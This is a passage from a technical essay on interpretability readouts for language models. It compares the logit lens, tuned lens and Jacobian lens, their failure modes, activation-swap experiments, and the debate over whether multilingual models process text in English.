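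The curve can also show what training contributed if an untrained network is used as a baseline. Darade and Thorat calculated how far training had closed the gap between the untrained network's $R^2$ and a perfect score. For the quotient at the $D$ token, this measure moved the best layer from layer 2 to layer 6, where training had closed only 33% of the gap. The corrected curve better reflects what the network learned, but it does not show whether the network uses the quotient. The swaps showed that the answer does not depend on this quotient at any layer.

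The curve doesn't show which layer is the last to use a concept. The curve could be flat whether the concept acts only at layer 5, at every layer, or at none.

To find where a concept acts, researchers can swap activations at each layer and plot the effect on the output. Swapping a token's activation in the first few layers is almost the same as changing the input, so an effect there shows that the token matters, but not that the network has already computed the concept. If the effect disappears at a later layer, the network may have finished using the information at that position, or later layers may be overriding the swap, as they perhaps did with the CLS token. Swapping activations at several positions at once can help distinguish these cases.

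## The logit lens and the tuned lens

Researchers can train a probe only for a concept they have already thought of. A lens doesn't have this limit, because it scores every token in the vocabulary and lists the highest-scoring ones. That makes lenses good for exploring. But as with a probe, the model may not use what a lens finds, and with a lens the top token may also be the wrong name for it.

### Unembedding a middle layer

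The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the simplest lens, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It treats a middle activation as if it were the last one:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding, "norm" is the rescaling just before it, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the result is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing.

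In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the lists tended to start as nonsense, then become words of roughly the right kind, and then good guesses. After "GPT-3, an aut", for instance, earlier layers gave "oreceptor" and later layers gave "oregressive".

The logit lens assumes that a concept in a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). This isn't guaranteed, because a network could rotate its activations at every layer and still compute exactly what GPT-2 computes. The logit lens would then give gibberish. Such rotations are unlikely in transformers because layers add to the residual stream, so a direction keeps its meaning by default, and because training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

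But even in GPT-2, the lens didn't always show the model's prediction early. Nostalgebraist gave the model a text that began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and went on "Other times, when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last layers. We can't tell from the lens whether the model retrieved the word that late or held it earlier in a form that the unembedding does not read.

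The logit lens worked less well on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that its top token for BLOOM and OPT 125M was often the input token in more than half the layers. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average predictions of a small Pythia model and one 75 times its size differed by 0.0068 bits.

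Common words can also hide more informative ones. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, applied the logit lens to "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. In the middle layers, both prompts produced similar lists of common words such as "not", "made" and "more". When Tuomi subtracted one activation from the other and unembedded the difference, food words such as "fried" and "crispy" appeared from layer 8 on, revealing a difference that the ordinary lens had missed.

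### Fitting a lens to the output

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is the tuned lens, which first passes the activation through a learned map:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates from layer $\ell$'s coordinates into the last layer's, and the vector $b_\ell$ can make up for what the later layers add on average. The model itself stays frozen. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues chose $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

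$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q_\ell)\big]$$

where $p$ is the model's final distribution over next tokens, $q_\ell$ is the lens's distribution, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the second is from the first. Because the target is the model's own output and not a label from a researcher, the lens gains nothing by learning facts the model doesn't know. It predicted text much better than the logit lens did, including on BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

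Unlike many developers of readouts, Belrose and colleagues ran a causal test. They searched for the directions whose ablation changed the lens's output most, then ablated the same directions in the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the contents of the ten most influential directions with those from another input and compared how the lens's and the model's outputs changed. The changes were more similar in later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

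These tests are evidence that the model uses the directions, but not that the lens labels them correctly. Suppose an activation represents Mars, and the lens already lists "red", although the model only works out the colour in later layers. Ablating the Mars direction changes both the lens's output and the model's answer, and swapping in a blue planet changes both from "red" to "blue". The lens therefore passes both tests even though it mislabels the activation.

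### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

Something very similar happens in practice. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts with an intermediate step that the model must work out but never states. In one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, and meaningless fragments below layer 58 (the paper numbers layers as percentages of depth). The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appeared in some of its lists, but ranked lower.

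A small calculation shows why. Let an activation have two coordinates, which the unembedding reads as the scores for "Mars" and "red". On prompts about Mars the middle layer holds $(1, 0)$, and on all others $(0, 0)$. In a share $p$ of the Mars prompts, the later layers look up the planet's colour and end with $(0, 1)$. In the rest they leave $(1, 0)$ as it is. If we now fit a linear map by least squares to predict the last activation from the middle one, its best prediction is the average outcome:

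$$A\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + b = \begin{pmatrix}1-p\\p\end{pmatrix}$$

The logit lens returns "Mars" on all of these prompts, which is what the activation encodes. The fitted lens ranks "red" first whenever $p$ is above one half, even on prompts where the later layers never retrieve the colour.

The tuned lens minimises KL divergence instead of squared error, but its ideal output is also an average. For any given activation, the loss is lowest when the lens outputs the mean of the model's final distributions over all training cases with that activation. The lens is therefore trained to predict what the later layers usually produce from an activation, and the activation's current content matters only insofar as it helps with that prediction. As with an ordinary probe, the lens can use any information correlated with the output, even if the later layers don't use it.

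Real activations also contain information about what kind of answer is coming. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens detects the type of token from early layers and gives the most likely token of that type at every layer. On a protein sequence, it gave the next letter, and on a poem, it gave whitespace.

Gurnee and colleagues chose their side-by-side prompts to show these failures, so the prompts don't establish how common the failures are. A larger, more informative comparison covered six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that was a single token and appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The tuned lens ranked these concepts lower than the logit lens did, and it found almost none of them in two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. Yet at every depth it matched the model's final output better than the other lenses did, which is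 what it was trained to do. Better training would not fix this, because a lens could predict the output perfectly without listing the intermediate concepts.

In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage meant even less. The matrix $A_\ell$ did almost nothing there, and removing $b_\ell$ made the lens's output nearly identical to the logit lens's. The correction is the same for every input, so it can't reveal anything about a particular one. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens ignores its input in these layers, which is a little too strong because the activation still goes through the unembedding.

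The tuned lens can also detect information too late, because a linear map cannot do everything that later layers do. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes a case where an attention head's output points towards the answer only after a later feed-forward block has processed it. Both lenses give such a head a low score.

### Late readings and unstable names

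Joshua Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, found that the logit lens lags well behind the model on multiplication problems such as 7 × 24 = 168 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Batson recorded activations at the equals sign and at the digits of the answer, then replaced them, one layer at a time, with activations for a different answer. The replacement was the average activation over problems with the same digit in the same place, the average over problems with the same full answer, or the activation from a single problem.

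| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | About as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20 |
| Swapping activations | Very little effect at layer 20, a rise over layers 22 to 24, full effect by layer 24 |
| Logit lens | Barely starting to change by layer 24 |

The probe seems to detect the answer far too early. Batson suspects that it picks up information that attention has spread around before the feed-forward blocks have done any arithmetic. The lens detects the answer too late, since by layer 24 a swapped activation already determines what the model writes. The answer is probably present by then, along directions that the unembedding doesn't yet map to digits. The activation could instead hold the two factors, to be multiplied later, but the averaged swaps make this less likely. Problems with the same answer often have different factors, so averaging should remove most information about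 the factors. Batson suggests that a change of coordinates might make the answer visible.

A researcher who dated this computation by the layer at which a word first appears in the list would place it several layers too late, and one who trusted the probe would place it much too early.

The top tokens can also vary between training runs. Tuomi repeated the subtraction method on five networks that differed only in their random initialization. Every network contained the same contrast between prompts, but the average overlap between their top ten tokens was only 0.08. This figure probably overstates the disagreement, because it counts "tasty" and "delicious" as different even though they mean nearly the same thing. Still, a researcher who built a theory around one token would often have built a different theory from another training run. Tuomi advises treating the tokens as illustrations of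 a contrast within one network, not as a fixed code.

A token can also be too coarse a label, since "bug" gets a single score whether the text is about beetles or software. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits the rows of the unembedding into shared features to separate such senses. On a prompt about a programmer who reproduced a crash, the logit lens for Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" higher than "insect", and the features that contributed most to the difference related to software defects.

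### Do multilingual models think in English?

The best-known conclusion from the logit lens is that language models process text in English internally and translate it just before producing output. This conclusion depends on how the lens labels an activation, and researchers have since studied the question with interventions as well.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2, whose training data were about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. They gave it several French words with their Chinese translations, then a new French word to translate, such as "fleur" (flower). They chose single-token Chinese words with single-token English equivalents so they could compare the probabilities of "花" and "flower" at each layer.

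In the first half of the network, neither word had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply and then fell. The Chinese word overtook it and rose steeply in the last five layers. The pattern held for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. But when it only had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because training it to match the Chinese output would "optimize away" the English signal they were looking for.

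They propose that the middle layers work in an abstract "concept space" that happens to lie closer to English than to other languages. This is more cautious than the popular interpretation, which is that the model first writes an English answer and then translates it. The pattern may also depend on the model. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compares three models on reasoning tasks, some of them in Japanese, and reports that the lists for Qwen-3 turned to English earlier than those for the other two. It describes the logit lens as suggestive evidence, not causal evidence.

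#### The interventions

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found a similar English phase for content words in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences. They also found that steering vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors computed from text in the language of the input and output. The steering result is stronger evidence than a list of tokens, because a steering vector's success doesn't depend on how a lens decodes it. Another possible explanation for the result is that English vectors contain less noise, because models trained mostly on English represent English text more cleanly.

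Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). They examined its activations with their Jacobian lens, which replaces the tuned lens's fitted map with the average effect of small changes in an activation on later outputs. In the middle layers, the lens listed "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When they swapped the vectors for those two English words with the vectors for "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed to 长 ("long"). The lens also listed the word "Chinese". They took these results to suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and keeps track of the language it has to answer in.

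The swap shows that the model uses whatever the vector for "big" picks out. It's less clear that what it picks out is English.

#### Why English words might come first anyway

Neel Nanda, who helped identify the subspace illusion, worries that English tokens could rank high for other reasons. The vectors for a word and its translation probably have a lot in common and differ mostly in a part that marks the language. English vectors might also be longer, because English tokens are more common, and longer vectors produce more extreme scores.

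To see what would follow, write the vectors for "big" and 大 as

$$v_{\text{big}} = s_E\,(c_{\text{big}} + e), \qquad v_{大} = s_Z\,(c_{\text{big}} + z)$$

where $c_{\text{big}}$ is the shared concept, $e$ and $z$ mark English and Chinese, and $s_E$ and $s_Z$ set the lengths. Let $c_{\text{big}}$, $e$ and $z$ have length 1 and be at right angles to each other. An activation that holds only $c_{\text{big}}$ has nothing English about it. Yet it scores $s_E$ for "big" and $s_Z$ for 大, so "big" comes first whenever the English vectors are longer.

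The swap doesn't settle the matter either. It works out how much of each of the two vectors the activation contains and exchanges the amounts. If "long" has the vector $s_E\,(c_{\text{long}} + e)$, with $c_{\text{long}}$ at right angles to the rest, the exchange changes the activation by exactly

$$c_{\text{long}} - c_{\text{big}}$$

The English part $e$ cancels, so swapping the Chinese vectors for 大 and 长 would make the same change, and the model should answer 长 in both cases. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses a concept of bigness to produce a Chinese answer, but it would have given the same result if that concept belonged to no language.

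Some of the paper's other results are consistent with this. Gurnee and colleagues examined three features involved in translating into French. According to the lens, the input side of one feature responds to "water" in several languages together with common French words, and its output side promotes "eau". The feature appears to combine a concept with a language marker to produce a word, although the researchers used the same lens to read these roles from the weights.

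#### When the lens learns from Chinese text

He and colleagues found a more direct problem with drawing conclusions from fitted lenses. They fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the first gave "London" and the second gave "伦敦", the Chinese for London. The table shows how often two lenses disagreed about the top token on 80 prompts for Ministral-3-8B:

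| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Two fitted on different English texts | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two fitted on different Chinese texts | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

On 39 of 80 prompts with Qwen3.5-9B, the English-fitted lens gave mostly Latin script across the layers, while the Chinese-fitted lens gave mostly Chinese. Fitting each lens on 300 texts instead of 100 made this split less frequent, but the top tokens still disagreed about as often. Someone with only the Chinese-fitted lens could have concluded that the model thinks in Chinese.

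The logit lens and the tuned lens gave the same concept more often than the same token. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, their top tokens matched on 49% of prompts, but on 75% of prompts the same feature of the unembedding contributed most to the scores of both top tokens. For example, "London" and its Chinese translation, "伦敦", shared such a feature.

This result undermines the English reading of Gurnee and colleagues' lists more than that of Wendler and colleagues' curves, because the curves come from the logit lens, which isn't fitted to any text. The length of the English vectors is a more serious concern for those curves. Nanda still thinks the overall evidence suggests that English is the default, and suspects that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English. Wendler and colleagues' account, in which the concepts are abstract but lie closer to English, also explains the steering results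 without requiring the model to translate anything.

A better test would ablate the language marker, the part that English words have in common, and leave the concept alone. If the middle layers work in English, this should disrupt the model's answers even to Chinese questions that involve no English. It should have little effect if the concepts aren't tied to any language.

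## The Jacobian lens, a readout built from causal effects

The tuned lens learns which outputs usually follow an activation. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead scores each token in the vocabulary by how much a small push on the activation would, on average, raise the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published it in July 2026.

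Because the score is a causal effect, this lens gives some evidence that the model uses a concept, not just that the concept can be read. But the effect is an average over many texts, and a concept that usually affects the output may have no effect on a particular prompt.

### Averaging the Jacobian

A small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, spreads through the later layers. Attention also carries it to later positions, so it can shift the final activation at position $t$ and at every position after it. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes each shift to first order. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of positions $t$ and $u$ in which $u$ is the same as $t$ or comes later. With $L$ for the last layer, the result is

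$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\; t \le u}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,u}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The lens uses this one matrix in place of all the later layers:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Each token $w$ has a vector $v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Apart from the rescaling, the lens ranks tokens by $v_w^\top h_\ell$.

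The average includes later positions because models often compute information before the position where they use it. Neel Nanda gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited. After reading "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves "basketball", but the next word is unlikely to be "basketball", so a lens that measures only effects on the next word could easily miss it.

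A simple example shows why the average also covers many prompts. Let $x$ be 1 in texts about spiders, which make up 1% of all texts, and 0 in the rest. The later layers pass $x$ on unchanged as the score for "spider". They also use $x$ to give "8", the number of legs, a score of $2\max(0,\,x-\tfrac12)$. In a text about spiders both scores are 1, but their derivatives are 1 and 2, so a Jacobian from that text alone would rank "8" above "spider". In the other texts the derivative for "8" is 0. The averages are therefore 1 for "spider" and 0.02 for "8", so the lens ranks "spider", the concept already present at this layer, first. A least-squares fit would give both a slope of 1, which is why a tuned lens can show concepts that the model only computes in later layers.

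The vector $v_w$ is an average gradient, so it differs from both the filter and the pattern discussed earlier. In the network that outputs $h_1 + h_2$ from the activation $(z+n,\;n)$, the gradient is $(1,1)$. Moving the activation in this direction changes the output most per unit of distance, but the dot product of the activation with the gradient is $z + 2n$, which mixes the concept $z$ with the noise $n$.

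### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

One of the test prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and in the middle layers the J-lens lists "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model uses this concept, the researchers put the two animals' vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_{\text{spider}}\;\; v_{\text{ant}}]$ and computed

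$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad \hat h = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ contains the coefficient of each vector in the activation, and $\sigma$ swaps the two coefficients. The part of the activation orthogonal to both vectors does not change.

The pseudoinverse is needed because similar concepts have similar vectors. Suppose $v_{\text{spider}} = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_{\text{ant}} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3, 0, 5)$. Projecting $h$ onto the ant vector gives 1.8, even though $h$ consists of three units of "spider" and an unrelated part. The pseudoinverse accounts for the overlap and gives the amounts of "spider" and "ant" as $c = (3, 0)$. Swapping these amounts gives $(0, 3)$ and a new activation of $(1.8, 2.4, 5)$, which consists of three units of "ant" and the same unrelated part.

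When the researchers made this swap at every token position over a range of middle layers, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

They repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, which require an unstated intermediate fact, and chose each replacement at random from the same category. The predicted answer ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

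Another experiment tested whether different lookups use the same vector. If they do, swapping "France" for "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps made the predicted answer the model's top answer, and 101 did so at double strength. Countries swapped most reliably and number words did poorly. Most failures occurred where the activation contained little of the original concept's vector. The model may handle small numbers without these vectors, or the lens may have the wrong vectors for them, and we can't tell which from a failed swap. The model also does some tasks, such as continuing a passage in the language it is written in, without using the lens vectors even when they are strongly present.

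#### Arithmetic in order

Opus 4.5 correctly completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The J-lens showed neither intermediate result, 21 or 42, in roughly the first third of the network. Both then rose in the rankings together with the answer, 49, and the three separated around layer 71 (on the paper's scale of 0 to 100). The number 21 reached the top first, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers.

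The calculation has to go in this order. Gurnee and colleagues recorded 25 evenly spaced layers, and 21 and 42 appear only about two recorded layers apart, so the boundaries may be less sharp than they look. But interventions at the same depths also changed the computation. Nanda finds this persuasive because those interventions used average differences between activations instead of lens vectors, so they wouldn't share the lens's errors.

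### Inside and outside the lens directions

A concept such as China may occupy many directions in an activation, and the lens vector for "China" is only one of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged activations over prompts that imply the country through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average activation across all the concepts.

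They approximated this vector with a sum of 25 lens vectors, each with a weight of zero or more. The sum is the inside part, and it typically explained 10 to 15% of the concept vector's variance. The outside part is everything left over. They then swapped each part between concepts on 90 two-hop prompts:

| What they swapped | Predicted answer on top |
|---|---|
| The two concepts' own lens vectors | 60% |
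| Inside part | 61% |
| Outside part | 28% |
| Outside part, with the inside part held fixed | 6% |

In the last row, they reset the concept's lens coordinates to their values from the unmodified run at every position and layer. Without this, later layers could detect the new concept from the part outside the lens directions and write it back into them. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests this usually happened.

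The outside part is much larger than the other part, so its failure wasn't due to small size. A probe should also find it easily, because it contains most of what distinguishes China from the other concepts. If the result holds generally, a probe trained to recognise China could rely mainly on directions that contribute little to the answer.

The split gave a similar result when the researchers asked a model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part and 88% for the plain lens vectors. The inside part explained only 6 to 7% of the variance here.

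### The circularity objection

Gurnee and colleagues chose the lens directions by their effect on the output, so it is unsurprising that pushing along them affects the output, or that the remaining directions affect it less. They concede part of this, writing that some link between the lens and what the model says is to be expected "by construction". The experiment with sports is therefore weak evidence, because the vector used to make the model say "rugby" was one that has that effect on average.

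The two-hop results are harder to dismiss this way. The ant vector makes "ant" more likely by definition, but the definition doesn't imply that the model should answer "6". The same goes for a rhyming experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 was completing a couplet and planned to end it with "fight". Swapping the "fight" vector for the "light" vector changed the model's next word, which neither vector names, from "coming" to "morning", and the line ended "morning light".

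A subtler objection is that the ant vector might already contain some of the vector for "6". Write the two animals' vectors as

$$v_{\text{spider}} = s + \varepsilon v_8, \qquad v_{\text{ant}} = a + \varepsilon v_6$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount of hidden answer, $v_8$ and $v_6$ have length 1, and all four components are at right angles. If the activation contains one unit of $v_{\text{spider}}$, swapping the animals changes it by

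$$(a - s) + \varepsilon(v_6 - v_8)$$

Swapping the answer "8" for "6" changes it by $\varepsilon(v_6 - v_8)$. If only the hidden answer mattered, both swaps would have the same effect at every layer.

In successful trials with Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This is good evidence against a hidden answer along the lens's answer vectors. An early layer could still hold the answer in another form, as Batson suspected in the multiplication problems where the logit lens lagged behind the model. The timing also varies between prompts. When Nanda and two collaborators repeated the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts Nanda looked at.

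The inside/outside split answers less of the objection, because the division into two parts depended on the lens, even though the concept vector itself did not. The 25 lens vectors could come from anywhere in the vocabulary, so the inside part of "China" might include "Beijing". If it did, swapping it would supply the answer, and holding it fixed would block the answer whatever route the model took. The first problem is minor, because the two plain lens vectors, which name only the countries, worked just as well as the inside part. The second applies to the 6% figure. A useful comparison would hold the same number of unrelated lens vectors fixed and check whether the outside part still changed 28% of the answers.

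### Future tokens and the link to regression

Nanda accepts the paper's main claims and expects the J-lens to be a "useful (but limited) tool", mostly for suggesting hypotheses. Nanda thinks the model has something like a working memory, which the lens approximates by using the vocabulary as a list of labels, and expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. The errors should matter more for interventions than for reading, because ablating an inaccurate vector leaves part of the concept behind, and adding one also adds the error.

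Nanda also points to a comparison in the paper's appendix, where a version of the lens that counts only effects on the next token was only slightly better than the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts. Most of the measured gain therefore came from counting effects on later tokens, rather than from correcting for how representations change between layers, the purpose the paper gives when it introduces the method. Gurnee and colleagues report that even the next-token version looked better than the logit lens in earlier layers. Their scores may not reflect this because many concepts are still readable in late layers, where the logit lens works well.

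Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give figures that bear on the same question. For Qwen3-8B, they counted the combinations of layer and position at which the lens listed an intermediate concept among its top ten tokens:

| Position pairs used to fit the lens | Average over six tasks | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 |
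| Later positions only | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| The 20% with the largest Jacobians | 22.1 | 16.4 |
| The 1% with the largest Jacobians | 16.5 | 13.3 |

Later positions seem to matter for two-hop questions, where dropping them loses about a fifth of the readings. The average loss is smaller. The table doesn't include the logit lens, so it doesn't directly test Nanda's point. Yan and colleagues recommend keeping only the strongest 10 to 20% of position pairs and treating the rest as noise. That helped on average but not on two-hop questions.

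They also prove a theorem about what the averaged Jacobian means. Suppose the final activation is a function $f(h)$ of the middle one, and the middle one follows a Gaussian distribution with density $p$, mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For a Gaussian, $\nabla p = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)\,p$, so integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\int f(h)\,\nabla p(h)^\top dh = \mathbb{E}\big[f(h)(h-\mu)^\top\big]\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

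The right-hand side is the slope of a least-squares fit, so under these assumptions the J-lens would be the kind of regression that skips ahead. Yan and colleagues treat any departure from this slope as an error. They find the largest errors in early layers, and say this is why the J-lens gives mostly noise there.

Some of that "error" probably makes the lens useful. In the spider example, the concept is absent from 99% of texts, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. The least-squares slope for "8" is 1, while the average derivative is 0.02, and this difference keeps "8" from tying with "spider". The theorem also leaves out the rest of the prompt. Least squares attributes to an activation anything that tends to occur alongside it, while a derivative holds the other positions fixed.

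### Results on other models

#### Gemma

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared directions from the J-lens and the logit lens on the 34-layer open model Gemma-3-4B, and found that each suited a different kind of edit. Suppose a prompt lists five countries with their capitals, then gives France and leaves the capital for the model to fill in. To get "Tokyo" instead of "Paris", one can push the last token's activation towards "Tokyo", or replace "France" with "Japan" in the activation at the token "France" so that the model computes Japan's capital.

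The table shows the first layer from which a push worked for at least 90% of items, then how often swaps succeeded at the best layer. For the last column, the researchers copied the whole activation from a prompt containing the new word.

| Task | Logit-lens push | J-lens push | J-lens swap | Whole activation copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Layer 7 | Layer 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | Layer 6 | Layer 30 | 45% | 95% |
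| Word to antonym | Layer 7 | Layer 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | Layer 8 | Layer 27 | 1% | 88% |

At the layers where J-lens swaps worked best on the first two tasks, logit-lens swaps succeeded only 2% and 16% of the time. Random changes of the same size almost never worked. The two lenses' directions for a word are nearly unrelated in the early layers, with an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8, and become similar only near the top. Zahedi and colleagues explain that the logit-lens direction passes through the residual stream almost unchanged, and the model outputs the word. Later layers usually convert the J-lens direction into the word, but at the last token little processing remains to do this.

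With antonyms and translations, the model clearly uses the word at its own position, since copying the activation there changes most answers. But the J-lens misses it, ranking such a word only about 200th at its own token at layer 4. Words with more dictionary senses tend to rank worse. This happens because the lens averages over contexts. A country's name has much the same effect everywhere, but the effect of "flat", which has 24 senses in the dictionary used, depends on the text around it.

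The researchers also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The J-lens listed "Texas" at the token "Dallas" from layer 6, and again at the last token from layer 23. Swapping Texas for California at "Dallas" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Such swaps gave the new capital 92% of the time across 40 pairs of US cities, and 98% of the time for cities elsewhere. Swaps using logit-lens directions succeeded 38% and 25% of the time, respectively. The swaps used four times the ordinary strength, but random changes of the same size never worked.

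At the last token, the same swap gave the new capital in at most 8% of US pairs and 22% of the others. On the Dallas question, it made the model answer "California". The circularity objection predicts this result, because pushing the model towards a word should make it say that word. The lens shows "Texas" at both positions, and only the intervention shows that the model works out the capital from the earlier one.

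The order in which words appear in the readout can also mislead. For cities outside the US, the capital usually became readable at the last token no later than the country did. This suggests that the model had memorised the capital for each city, but swapping the country at the city's token nearly always changed the answer. The model may well have worked out the capital from the country before passing anything to the last token.

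#### GPT-2

An amateur's attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 failed. The test compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, with a near tie at the remaining layer. In early layers of GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it no lower than about 43rd.

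More data made no difference. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the fit improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, which was still far behind. When the experimenter deleted all but the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, the lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it only ever produced nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well by listing them whatever the activation contains. The remaining entries mostly reflected a few dimensions in which GPT-2's activations are abnormally large.

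Part of the write-up's explanation is that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, as Belrose and colleagues had noted. The choice of test also matters, because predicting the next token is different from finding intermediate concepts, as the tuned lens showed. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is harder to explain because its average explicitly includes future tokens. The experiment shows that the J-lens isn't simply a better logit lens, but it doesn't contradict the two-hop results on larger models.

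#### Minerva

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) tested the lens on Minerva-7B, an Italian model, using questions that contain a falsehood, such as how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has. The model accepted the falsehood in 29 of 125 prompts. The J-lens still listed the true name among its top ten tokens in 25 of those cases, and the logit lens did so in 21, a difference that chance could explain ($p = 0.125$). A probe trained to detect false premises detected the falsehood in 14 cases when restricted to the same layers, and in 18 at its best layer.

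For each of the 25 cases, the researchers removed one direction from the activations and had the model answer again. Removing the J-lens vector for the false name corrected 11 answers. Removing a random direction, the vector for an unrelated word, the vector for the true name or the probe's direction corrected none. Removing the false name's unembedding direction worked about as well as removing its J-lens vector: an automatic count found 12 corrections for the unembedding direction and 13 for the J-lens vector. Any advantage of the J-lens in this experiment was therefore in reading the activations, rather than in correcting the answers.

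Davide and Collovà conclude that a direction can be decodable without controlling what the model says. Their comparison with the probe is a bit unfair, though, because the probe learned to tell false premises from true ones in general, and removing that distinction leaves the name "London" in place. The 11 corrections may also be partly mechanical. In a separate check, removing the vector for a true name made the name disappear from 99 of 116 correct answers, so these vectors are good at stopping a model from saying a word. With "London" unavailable, the model may have said "Paris" because it was the next candidate, without having known the truth and suppressed it.

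### Early layers and longer names

The J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of a network, and it can only identify concepts that a single token can express.

Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails there. In *R-lens*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) argue that the lens fails because errors build up as derivatives pass backwards through many layers. For their R-lens, they leave the model's ordinary computation unchanged but alter how the backward pass treats three operations, aiming to make each operation's inputs, multiplied by their derivatives, add up to its output.

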